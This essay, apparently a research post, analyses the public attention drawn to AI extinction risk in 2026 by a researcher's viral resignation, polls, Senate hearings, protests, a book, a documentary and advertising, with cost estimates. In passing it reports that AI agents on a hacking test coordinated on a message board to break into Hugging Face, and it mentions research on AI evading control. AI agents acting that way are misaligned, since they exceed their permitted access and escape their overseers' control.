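Coxon left Anthropic with no stock in the company, so he could not profit if his warnings made it seem more valuable, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* also notes. Staff have to stay six months before any stock becomes theirs, and he left after four, according to Free Press Journal, which relays an interview he gave to Axios. Paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, which would mean he stayed about two months. The value of the stock he gave up is not public, but it may have been large, since Anthropic is one of the most valuable AI companies. He kept his shares in OpenAI.

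Coxon also had help from friends and people in the AI safety community. He says he decided to leave on his own and then asked them for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. They quickly spread his statements. Some of them were researchers at non-profit groups that have warned about catastrophe for years, and some of those groups' funders have ties to effective altruism. AI enthusiasts who think the fears are overblown call this a coordinated plot.

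Sceptics cited by paddo say that the *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo thinks this was an ordinary press embargo, which seems right, since the Future of Life Institute probably used one for its superintelligence letter. Coxon told an interviewer that the scale of the response surprised him.

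The help must have mattered at the start, because someone who has never posted before has few or no followers. Almost nobody would have seen the thread unless other people or a newspaper had pointed to it. The coverage still counts as earned media if nobody paid for it, but its cost should include the hours that Coxon's advisers spent, just as the cost of an open letter includes the work of organising it. Even a hundred hours at the $150,000 salary assumed earlier would come to only about $7,500.

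Help from other groups can't alone explain why Coxon's resignation reached more people than the earlier ones. Many of the same groups existed in 2024 and would have had good reason to share Leike's post, and Leike was already well known in the field.

### Did the summer's incidents prepare the public?

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that two events had made people more receptive to warnings about AI by September. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and an OpenAI model had solved a famous problem in mathematics. Understanding AI also points to a summer of stories about companies struggling to control their agents.

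The incidents probably helped, but they were not enough on their own. The July letter came soon after the hack, yet there is no sign that it drew a response like September's. Joe Benton, who had been on the same Olympiad team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His departure seems to have attracted little notice, although the news was much the same then as it was two weeks later.

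O'Callahan's resignation also fits Lambert's explanation poorly. He quit after Coxon had made AI risk a national subject, when the public should have been most receptive, yet he doesn't seem to have drawn a comparable response. He may have received less attention because he came second and editors want something new, and because his claim was milder. Either way, a receptive public did not make every resignation a major story.

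Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Three separate polling sources show American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. When Hinton left Google, there was no such backlash for his warning to draw on.

Opposition to data centres might explain why politicians responded to Coxon so quickly. Within about two days Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI. That opposition is a weaker explanation of why people shared the post. Coxon's warning had little to do with electricity bills, and the opposition had been building for six months without drawing much attention to Benton or the July letter.

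The mathematical result fits the timing better. On the day of Coxon's thread, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases that had been open for almost a century. Coxon wrote in his second post that AI would be able to "revolutionize any field overnight" and that everyone had already witnessed the progress. Readers who had seen the mathematics news had a reason to believe him. Still, most people who worry about their children's future have never heard of Navier–Stokes, and nobody can tell from the day's total how much each announcement contributed.

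A viral essay from February counts against any explanation that relies on the summer's events. Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, wrote that AI would soon take over most office work. His essay had more than 55 million views on X in a day, according to Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, and 73 million soon afterwards, according to QOSHE. Shumer had not resigned, and the Hugging Face hack was five months away. Sharma did resign that month and drew about a million views. There was already a large audience for alarming posts about AI in February, although Shumer's was about jobs rather than extinction.

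### Did colleagues or the wording make the difference?

Paddo argues that Coxon's post spread because people still working at AI companies agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg and paddo describe Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but he had already left.

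Hubinger's reply came early enough to have contributed to the post's initial spread, but the comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came too late. Stanciuc's article went online at about 3:30 a.m. in New York on 9 September and already quoted Hubinger, so his reply could have helped the post reach 86 million views that morning. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but only on 13 September, when the post already had 169 million views. The lost shares can't have caused the initial burst either, because Coxon told Axios about them on the Wednesday, when the post had already spread.

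Support from senior people was not new, though. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in the same month as Leike, and the heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 statement. Hubinger added a number and an admission about his own employer, and he intended to stay there. This made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled ex-employee, and it gave journalists a second story. Only X's own data could show how many people found the post through Hubinger's reply.

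Coxon's wording was also different. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike complained mainly about one company's priorities. Sharma wrote about several dangers and his own integrity. Coxon told readers who would die, by when, and that the people building the technology believed it. He also relied on insiders' private fears rather than his own forecast, which is easier to accept from an unknown 27-year-old. Lambert's remark that fear sells applies much better to Coxon's third post than to anything Leike wrote.

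Extinction had been in the news before, however, including in the one-sentence statement of 2023. People who saw Coxon's post were also less likely to repost it than people who saw Sharma's. Coxon got about one repost for every 1,000 views, and Sharma got about five. This doesn't show that Sharma's text was better, because a post's first readers tend to be the most interested, and the repost rate usually falls as the post reaches strangers. But the figures do weaken the case that Coxon's post spread because its wording was unusually compelling.

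Researchers could measure the effect of the wording by showing the texts of Leike, Sharma and Coxon, without names or dates, to random groups of people and asking whether they would share them. If Coxon's text did no better than the others, its reach would have to come from the circumstances.

Coxon's job may have mattered too. Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and Sharma worked on safeguards, so a cynic could say that warnings were part of their jobs. Coxon worked on making the models more capable, and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. This background makes his warning more surprising, but O'Callahan also worked on speeding up AI, and his warning did not reach as many people.

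### How much was chance?

Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. One person expresses a belief, others repeat it, and it seems more plausible each time people come across it, whatever the evidence. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more right than Sharma or Hinton.

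Cascades often start for trivial reasons. An influential account may share a post at a busy hour, or X's software may show it to a few more people early on, and each new viewer makes further sharing more likely. Two equally good posts can therefore reach very different audiences. If a post first reaches 10,000 people and each round of sharing brings in 1.5 times as many viewers as the last, the total after 20 rounds is about 100 million. If each round brings in 1.2 times as many, the total is less than 2.5 million. A small early advantage, from luck or a well-timed newspaper story, could produce a gap as large as the one between Coxon and Leike.

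So chance probably played a large part in how many views Coxon got, but a smaller part in his doing well at all. He had the clearest and most frightening message in the table and a national newspaper behind him, and people inside the company agreed with him within hours, all at a time when AI was already in the news. Those advantages make several million views unsurprising, but reaching 170 million also took luck, which nobody could have planned on. With one success and so few comparable cases, we can't tell how much each advantage contributed.

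### How far did AI rise as a political issue?

David Shor, a Democratic pollster at Blue Rose Research, wrote on X that the salience of AI had increased as much in one week as in the previous year. Asked where AI now ranked in importance to voters, he said 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Both claims appear in Mowshowitz's round-up.

Shor gave no field dates, sample size or question wording. He may have meant the week that began with Coxon's post, but that week also included Amodei's widely covered call on 12 September for slower AI progress. If he meant a later week, the link to Coxon would be even weaker.

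In Blue Rose Research's earlier *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues early in 2026, after gaining more importance over the previous year than any other issue. By the autumn it had quickly risen seven places, but it was still in the middle of the list. We don't know how many of those places it gained in Shor's one week, and its rank also depends on how the other 38 issues moved.

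Voters had long been more likely to believe in the danger than to treat it as an important political issue. In a poll that the magazine The Argument ran before Coxon resigned, a quarter of voters thought that AI could cause human extinction but did not rank it as an important issue, and only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, and a colleague argued that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see an effect on their own lives, and that a crisis could change this quickly. Shor's jump fits this argument, although the crisis was mostly a news story.

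### Did the rise last?

Coxon's post was getting almost no new views by the middle of September, as expected for a viral post. Mowshowitz noticed that X users paid little attention to a Senate hearing on rogue AI a few weeks later. Interest in the wider subject could have outlasted the post, but the evidence from October is opinion polls, which measure concern better than attention.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In Shor's data, 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat" to humanity's survival. But in an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a high risk of human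 extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% a high risk of many lost jobs. The gap between that 33% and Quinnipiac's 73% probably reflects the different questions more than any change of mind, since it is much easier to be concerned about a potential threat than to call a risk high.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in an AP-NORC poll released on 8 October. Blue Rose found 57% in January. The seven-point increase might be real, but the two pollsters used different samples and probably different wording. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), from 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. At the end of October, days before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos,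 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Pollsters and editors were still covering the subject seven weeks after the resignation, which is a modest sign of lasting attention.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes Chapman University's annual survey of fears, released in October, in which AI entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI harming the economy seventh. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, so Coxon's September resignation can't have influenced them. If anything, they show that fear of AI was already rising and that much of it was not about extinction.

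YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the longest series. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Two readings three years apart can't show how much of the liberal increase came after 8 September. But since conservative concern hardly changed, anything that frightened both sides equally, including Coxon's post, can have had only a limited effect by the time YouGov asked.

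Google Trends could show whether attention lasted. A single daily chart from 1 February to 28 October 2026 could cover Sharma's resignation, the July letter, Coxon's thread and the seven weeks after it. Searches for "Jacob Coxon" would almost certainly have fallen sharply by then. Comparing searches for "AI extinction" in late October with those in August, before his thread, would be more useful. Blue Rose could also rank the issues again to measure salience. If AI were still around 22nd place several months after the resignation, its rise in the ranking would have outlasted the news coverage.

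## What attention have hearings, protests and books brought, and at what cost?

Coxon's thread reached 150 million views in about two days. Hearings, marches and books take weeks or years to prepare, and the organisers can choose the date but can't control what else is in the news. AI would probably have received some of the coverage these events get anyway. For example, a reporter who writes about a hearing on a hack might otherwise have written about the hack itself.

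### Two Senate hearings

Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, where he asked Congress to regulate his own industry and proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. The chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing an AI imitation of his own voice. Newspapers and television covered the hearing widely, probably because the head of the company behind ChatGPT was asking for rules and broadcasters had a good clip. Little of the hearing concerned extinction. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman AI threatened the continued existence of humanity, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

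Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at that hearing, chaired another on 30 September 2026, in a subcommittee that normally deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The official notice, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), lists five witnesses. Three came from organisations that study the dangers of advanced AI: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024. The others were a law professor and an executive from an industrial security firm.

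The main example at the hearing was the hack of Hugging Face. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking skills, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots". The testimony was much closer to AI risk than Blumenthal's 2023 remarks about jobs.

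But it seems to have drawn a smaller audience. Detailed reports came from outlets that specialise in Congress or technology policy, such as Roll Call, Broadband Breakfast and Tech Policy Press, which published Liu's article. The X user Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, posted little during the hearing because he assumed others would cover it, then found that few had watched. Nobody seems to have published viewing figures for either hearing, so the comparison depends on who covered each one, which is weak evidence.

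Altman's absence probably reduced the attention the hearing received. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. OpenAI replied that it had received the invitation only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The hearing also took place a day after President Trump met the heads of AI companies, who signed a set of voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding". The meeting was an easier story to tell than testimony from five experts most viewers had never heard of.

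### Why a hearing tends to follow attention

Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, to announce an investigation of the hack, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October and held the hearing on 30 September. He also wrote that "just this week" three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, which quotes the letter.

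Hawley's staff probably began work before Coxon resigned, since they are unlikely to have written 16 detailed questions about OpenAI's procedures overnight. The hack was reason enough for an investigation. Coxon and his colleagues gave Hawley another argument for one and an audience that had just heard the same warning on television. The hack drew attention to the danger more than two months before the hearing, and Coxon did so about three weeks before it.

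The 2023 hearing fits this pattern, since Altman testified nearly six months after ChatGPT's release and seven weeks after the pause letter reached the press. Committee chairs have good reasons to wait until a subject is in the news, because senators want voters to notice their work and a recent incident gives witnesses something concrete to explain. A campaign group will therefore struggle to get a hearing on a subject nobody is discussing. Nor should a group credit a hearing with all the coverage that follows it.

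Some of the coverage was new, though. OpenAI replied publicly to Hawley's invitation, and Hawley used the occasion to promote a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design. Reporters could also connect the hearing to a lawsuit that a legal non-profit had filed on the Tuesday over the hack. None of this would have been much of a story in August. The hearing probably helped keep the hack in the specialist press for a few more days.

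The hearing may have mattered more for the senators than for the public. Tenobrus thought nearly all of them knew the details of the hack and understood terms such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). One senator asked whether to make recursive self-improvement illegal. Tenobrus also believed that every senator wanted new legislation quickly, but he was delighted by the event, and reporters were more restrained. Roll Call found that most of the Republicans stressed competition with China. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

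Testifying costs little compared with the investigations behind it. If the three witnesses from AI risk organisations each used two weeks of staff time at the $150,000 salary assumed earlier, the total would be about $17,000 before travel. Painter could describe what the agents had done only because METR had spent far longer examining them. But METR would have done that work without a hearing, so most of its cost shouldn't be counted as a cost of the coverage.

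### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI, an international campaign group, has called since 2023 for a worldwide pause in the development of the most powerful AI. Joseph Miller, who runs its British branch, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and one other campaigner took part in the branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. The table shows turnout since then, including at the San Francisco marches organised by a separate group, Stop the AI Race.

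| Date | Place | Marchers or protesters |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, outside Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | About 300 |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Between 200 and 400 |
| 15 September 2026 | London, Downing Street | No count |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About 24 |
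| October 2026 | Across the United States | No count |
| Late November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" |

The February march went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Transformer's independent report, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, estimates 300 people at the peak and cites a count of 500 over the whole day from Pull the Plug, the other main organiser. The difference probably comes from the public assembly that followed the march. Transformer notes that both figures are tiny compared with London's large protests for other causes.

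About half the marchers came over concerns other than extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the group's leader, reports that PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms AI already causes, were present in equal numbers. Transformer's reporter met people who worried about cognitive development or thought AI was mostly good for making memes. So perhaps 150 people marched mainly about AI risk as this comparison defines it. The coalition may have helped with publicity, since it doubled the crowd and gave journalists a story about old opponents working together.

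*MIT Technology Review*, *The Independent* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered the march. That is good coverage for 300 people, but the organisers had a record to announce, and it will be harder to get the same coverage for another march that size.

Hunger strikes can interest reporters with far fewer people than a march needs. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, stopped eating outside DeepMind's London office, and Guido Reichstadter did the same outside Anthropic's in San Francisco. Trazzi first gained attention this way, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), and later organised the San Francisco marches. A hunger strike costs almost no money, but the strikers risk their health, and few people would do it twice.

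Trazzi's group asks the head of every major AI company to commit to a pause if all the others do. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, about a collective pause, and he answered, "I think so." The strike may have helped prompt journalists to ask about a pause, but the idea had been in the news since the 2023 letter.

### Did Coxon's resignation bring people onto the streets?

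The July march in San Francisco may have been larger than London's. Financial Express reports about 400 marchers, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* takes its figure from the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Hunter (2026) reports hundreds in *Photos*, a picture report for the local site Mission Local. The march took place before the hack of Hugging Face became public.

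Nine days after Coxon resigned, Trazzi's group marched again and about two dozen people came, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. That was about a tenth of the July turnout, even though AI risk was on national television that week and Altman and Amodei were both speaking at Dreamforce, a technology conference that had brought around 43,000 people to the city. Timing explains some of the difference, because the July march was on a Saturday and this one was on a Thursday morning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had also advertised the July march in its newsletter. Even so, such a large drop is evidence against the idea that concern readily turns into marching.

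The September march drew only two dozen people, but a local television station covered it, and so did Africanews, which serves another continent, in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). A march that small would not normally interest an international broadcaster, so almost all of the attention must have come from the resignation, the conference and OpenAI's recent disclosures about its models' behaviour. For publicity alone, the organisers therefore lost little by the poor turnout.

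In Britain, the resignation brought tens of thousands of people into PauseAI UK's campaign within days, Foot reports. Protesters gathered at Downing Street on 15 September, and hundreds marched through London in late November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Even if 900 people marched and all of them were new supporters, they would be fewer than one in twenty of 20,000 sign-ups. Joining a mailing list is easy, and many who joined may live far from London.

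At the nationwide October protest, which included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, protesters demanded a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Without an attendance count, we can't tell whether Americans became more willing to march after September.

PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months, though it calls the trend very rough. At that rate, the 300 marchers in February would become about 730 by late November, but "hundreds" fits both numbers equally well. In its review, the group also imagines a million people marching in Westminster, which would take nearly seven years at the same rate, until about the end of 2032. The group expects a serious AI accident to speed up growth, so its plan doesn't rely on steady doubling but does depend on an event it can't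 control.

PauseAI doesn't think persuading more people to worry about AI is what it does best, and it calls AI companies and AI's own progress "our most effective marketing tool". It sees its job as having volunteers and a march route ready when something happens. On that view, turnout is a measure of action, the last stage in the table, and its protests should not have to be judged by the attention they create.

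### What a march costs

PauseAI UK costs around £100,000 a year, including staff. Its review covers seven projects over roughly a year, including two conferences, a parliamentary debate and an open letter signed by 63 politicians. If the February march took a seventh of the budget, it cost about £14,000, or £48 for each of the 300 marchers, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. A volunteer offered to fund one of the conferences, which would leave more of the group's money for everything else.

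This leaves out what Pull the Plug spent and the marchers' own time. Three hundred people giving four hours each is 1,200 hours, about seven months of full-time work. Campaigners don't pay for that time, but the marchers could have spent it writing to their members of parliament.

Other projects may have got attention with fewer resources. The open letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and *Time* published the story first. The politicians signed it without pay. According to the review, the letter also got a result, because DeepMind gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to its next major model a couple of months later, though the company may already have been planning to do that. Still, a group with hardly any staff got an exclusive story about a named company, which compares well with a march that needed several organisations to cooperate.

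### How a book got into the news

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025), the authors' own institute. Neither MIRI's account of the launch nor its review of the year includes a sales figure.

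A bestseller rank is a poor measure of the attention a book has drawn. It depends on what other books sold that week, and advance orders count towards the first week's total. MIRI explained this to its readers in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, urged them to buy the book that week and suggested getting several copies as Christmas presents. Publishers hope for such a rush, but it means that people who already agreed with the book helped to put it on the list, and MIRI could then present it to everyone else as a bestseller.

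Interviews probably reached far more people than the book. The *New York Times* profiled Yudkowsky, *The Atlantic* printed an edited excerpt, and the authors appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, with Hank Green and on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, reaching audiences on both the left and the right. MIRI says these appearances have received millions of views in total, but doesn't break the figure down by programme. Regular listeners would have heard another guest that week if the authors hadn't appeared.

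Reviewers were often polarised, with some calling the book essential and others dismissing it. This disagreement hardly reduced the attention the book received, and may even have led more editors to commission a review. It could matter a great deal for concern about AI risk, though, because someone who learned of the argument only from a hostile review may have come away reassured.

The book seems to have created more of its own attention than the hearings or the marches did. It came out ten months before the hack and a year before Coxon's thread. Newspaper book pages would otherwise have reviewed something else, probably on another subject, so their reviews added to coverage of AI risk. Coverage by technology reporters added less, because they would have written about AI anyway, though perhaps not about extinction. The book also benefited from earlier publicity. Yudkowsky had been well known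 since his *Time* essay in 2023, and ChatGPT had already made editors interested in AI.

The book has also kept producing occasions for coverage. MIRI reported in its newsletter that by the summer of 2026 it was out in seven translations, with German and Mandarin editions still to come. The animation channel Rational Animations had made a video inspired by one of its chapters. Soares was still giving talks about it, including one at Harvard where the audience answered a survey about AI before and after. Attention to a letter or a viral post usually fades within weeks, but a book can still give its authors a reason to speak in public a year later.

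MIRI reported at the end of 2025 that mainstream coverage of AI companies now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence and that strangers seemed more aware of the issue. Its evidence was mostly its own staff's conversations, and it said it was too early to judge the effect. No poll asked the same people about extinction just before and just after the launch, so there is little evidence to check those impressions against.

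### The effect on Representative Casar

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, seems to have been one of the book's most important readers. Mowshowitz writes that the book itself convinced Casar of the danger, which prepared him to react after the hack and Coxon's resignation. In September 2026 Casar and Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Casar said at the time that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

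Mowshowitz doesn't quote Casar on the book, so this is a second-hand account from a writer who shares the authors' worries. MIRI also says that several members of Congress, whom it doesn't name, told it the book had influenced their thinking. The timing makes Mowshowitz's account plausible, because Casar had a position when most of his colleagues were still looking for one, and it would have been strange for him to co-sponsor a ban so soon after the news without having thought about it before.

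Soares told *New York* magazine, in a passage that Mowshowitz reprints, that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, he arranged to see one representative in Washington, and about six came with questions such as "How much time do we have?" The resignation created that demand, and a year of publicity for the book had made Soares an obvious person to ask. No one knows how many of the representatives would have found another adviser without the book.

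Casar's case also shows that views are a limited measure of a book's influence. If the book changed one vote in Congress, or one bill, its reach hardly matters. A campaign can't plan for this, though, because it can send every member a copy but can't make them read it.

### What the book cost

MIRI spent 18 months preparing its book's launch and hired an outside publicist, on top of the work of its publisher, Little, Brown. MIRI has said that the book has cost far more to produce and promote than it has brought in, and that it expects no net income from sales. Its communications team had roughly seven full-time staff at the end of 2025, including both authors.

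MIRI has not said how much the book cost, but its budgets allow a rough estimate. It expected to spend $7.1 million in total in 2025, including research, and projected about $8 million for 2026, of which $3.2 million was for outreach. If outreach took the same share in 2025, it cost about $2.8 million that year, or $4.2 million over 18 months at that rate. Adding a proportional share of MIRI's running costs would raise this to about $6 million.

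These figures are almost certainly too high, because the team had other work and some of the outreach budget went on meetings with policymakers. A low estimate would be about $800,000, assuming seven people at $150,000 a year spent half their time on the book for 18 months. The range is therefore from under $1 million to about $6 million, excluding the publisher's own spending. Even the low estimate is about forty times what the February march cost PauseAI UK.

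The book's success did not bring in money quickly. That winter, MIRI launched its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured all of a $1.6 million matching grant. Even added together, the two sums fall well short of the target. Some large gifts followed in 2026, but MIRI doesn't attribute them to the book.

### The documentary

*The AI Doc* opened in American cinemas in March 2026. The film's team told MIRI that it sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, more than the average documentary sells in its whole run. It later went to the streaming service Peacock, which would normally bring a much larger audience, but no viewing figures are public. MIRI, which wants the film to succeed, says the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass".

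The film sold 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, while Coxon's post got 170 million views, but the gap in time spent is smaller. If the film lasts about 100 minutes, its audience spent 8 million minutes watching it. If each view of Coxon's post lasted five seconds, which is a guess, the total was about 14 million minutes. The film probably got more attention than its ticket sales suggest.

MIRI prompted some of the audience to see the film. Its only part in making it was interviews with two of its staff, but in March it asked its supporters to help make the release a success, and later to post reviews and tell their friends. Many of those supporters would already have been convinced, so fewer than 80,000 people must have heard the argument for the first time. The film came out four months before the Hugging Face hack, so unlike the autumn hearing it had no single incident to draw on, although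 cinemas might not have shown a documentary about AI if the subject had been obscure.

The film's budget and final box office don't appear to be public. At an assumed $12 a ticket, it would have taken about $960,000 in its first ten days, part of which cinemas keep. The film's backers bore the cost and the risk, while the campaign groups that promoted it contributed only some staff time and a few newsletters.

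## What attention have advertisements and sponsored videos about AI risk bought?

*The AI Doc* depended on ticket sales, whereas advertisers pay to reach people who are watching or reading something else. Four groups that warn about AI have tried this. FLI bought advertisements aimed at particular American states, and ControlAI sponsored YouTube videos. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, whose staff work unpaid, advertised on Reddit. MIRI released a short film that it planned to show in cinemas. None of them seems to have published both what it spent and how many people it reached.

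| Campaign | Began | Channel | Main subject | Budget | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect What's Human (FLI) | February 2026 | 60-second video ads, starting in five states | Jobs and children | Up to $8 million | Not public |
| Sponsored videos (ControlAI) | 2025 | YouTube | Extinction | Not public | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views for two videos |
| Reddit ads (AI Safety and Governance Fund) | Date unclear | Reddit posts | Extinction | Under $0.50 a click, total not public | Not public |
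| Do Not Accept (MIRI) | November 2026 | Website and film, with cinemas and New York outdoor ads planned | Extinction | Not public | Not public |

Anyone can check ControlAI's view counts on YouTube. The other figures come from the sponsors, who also use them to attract donors or press coverage.

### Why donors turned to the general public

For about a decade, rich technology donors who worried that AI could cause human extinction mostly tried to persuade elites. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to urge leading institutions to take the risk seriously, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, April 2026). Many of the people they funded went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

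Jeffrey Ladish also shifted his focus from research to communication. He left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control. After a couple of years he decided that there was plenty of research but a shortage of people who could explain it. He has since appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*. MIRI had already moved in this direction by 2024, when it planned to produce mostly introductory material. It still wanted to reach technical readers because it considered them its strongest advocates.

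FLI now pays creators directly. It launched a "digital media accelerator" in 2025, had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. If it spent that much for a full year, each project received about $40,000 on average. The separate Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, provided that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. The fellows' videos made on these terms are sponsored, but they need not be about AI risk, because a fellow could meet the condition with videos about automation at work.

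The creators' campaign Team Human, which began on 3 October 2026, is harder to classify because it is not clear who funds it. More than 60 well-known creators, including Mark Rober and the animation channel Kurzgesagt, lead the campaign and demand an international agreement to slow down AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Many of them published videos explaining why they had joined. If no organisation paid for those videos, they are earned media, and creators with huge audiences have begun making for free the kind of video ControlAI used to pay for. The campaign also covers deepfakes, mass surveillance and harm to children, so its view counts would overstate attention to extinction risk.

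Donors to these groups have to accept very different evidence. Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI choose numerical goals and compare their method to a company's sales funnel, in which staff track how many people move from each step to the next. They argue that even a new graduate can work on raising such a number, whereas nobody can "publish a book every week". In 2025, MIRI asked its donors for freedom to try unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. Both positions are reasonable, but ControlAI's gives outsiders more to check.

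### Ads about work and children

FLI launched its Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It said that it "could spend up to $8 million" in total and was initially investing six to seven figures in each state (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). All five states were due to elect a senator that November, which probably explains the choice. FLI presented the campaign as a response to the political groups that technology companies were funding to oppose regulation.

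News reports presented the $8 million maximum as the campaign's budget. Combs wrote the next day in *'Protect what's human'* of an "$8 million advertising blitz", and in March Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* called it an $8 million campaign. The actual spending could be far lower. If FLI had spent $100,000 in each state, the smallest six-figure sum, the total would have been $500,000.

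This uncertainty makes it hard to estimate how many people saw the ads. The five states have about 24 million adults between them. At the $9 CPM that Miotti and colleagues take as typical of YouTube, $8 million would buy about 890 million impressions, or 37 per adult, well above the seven to ten that marketers recommend. With $500,000, each adult would see an ad about twice, well below that range. Television would probably cost more, and a 60-second ad usually costs more than a short one.

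FLI doesn't appear to have published an evaluation or any audience figures, and no independent study seems to exist. Searches for the campaign's name are probably too rare in a state as small as Maine for Google Trends to be useful. A better test would have been to poll people in the five states and in similar states without the ads, before and after the launch, and ask whether they had seen anything about AI in the past month. FLI could still publish what it bought and where, which would at least show how many impressions the ads got.

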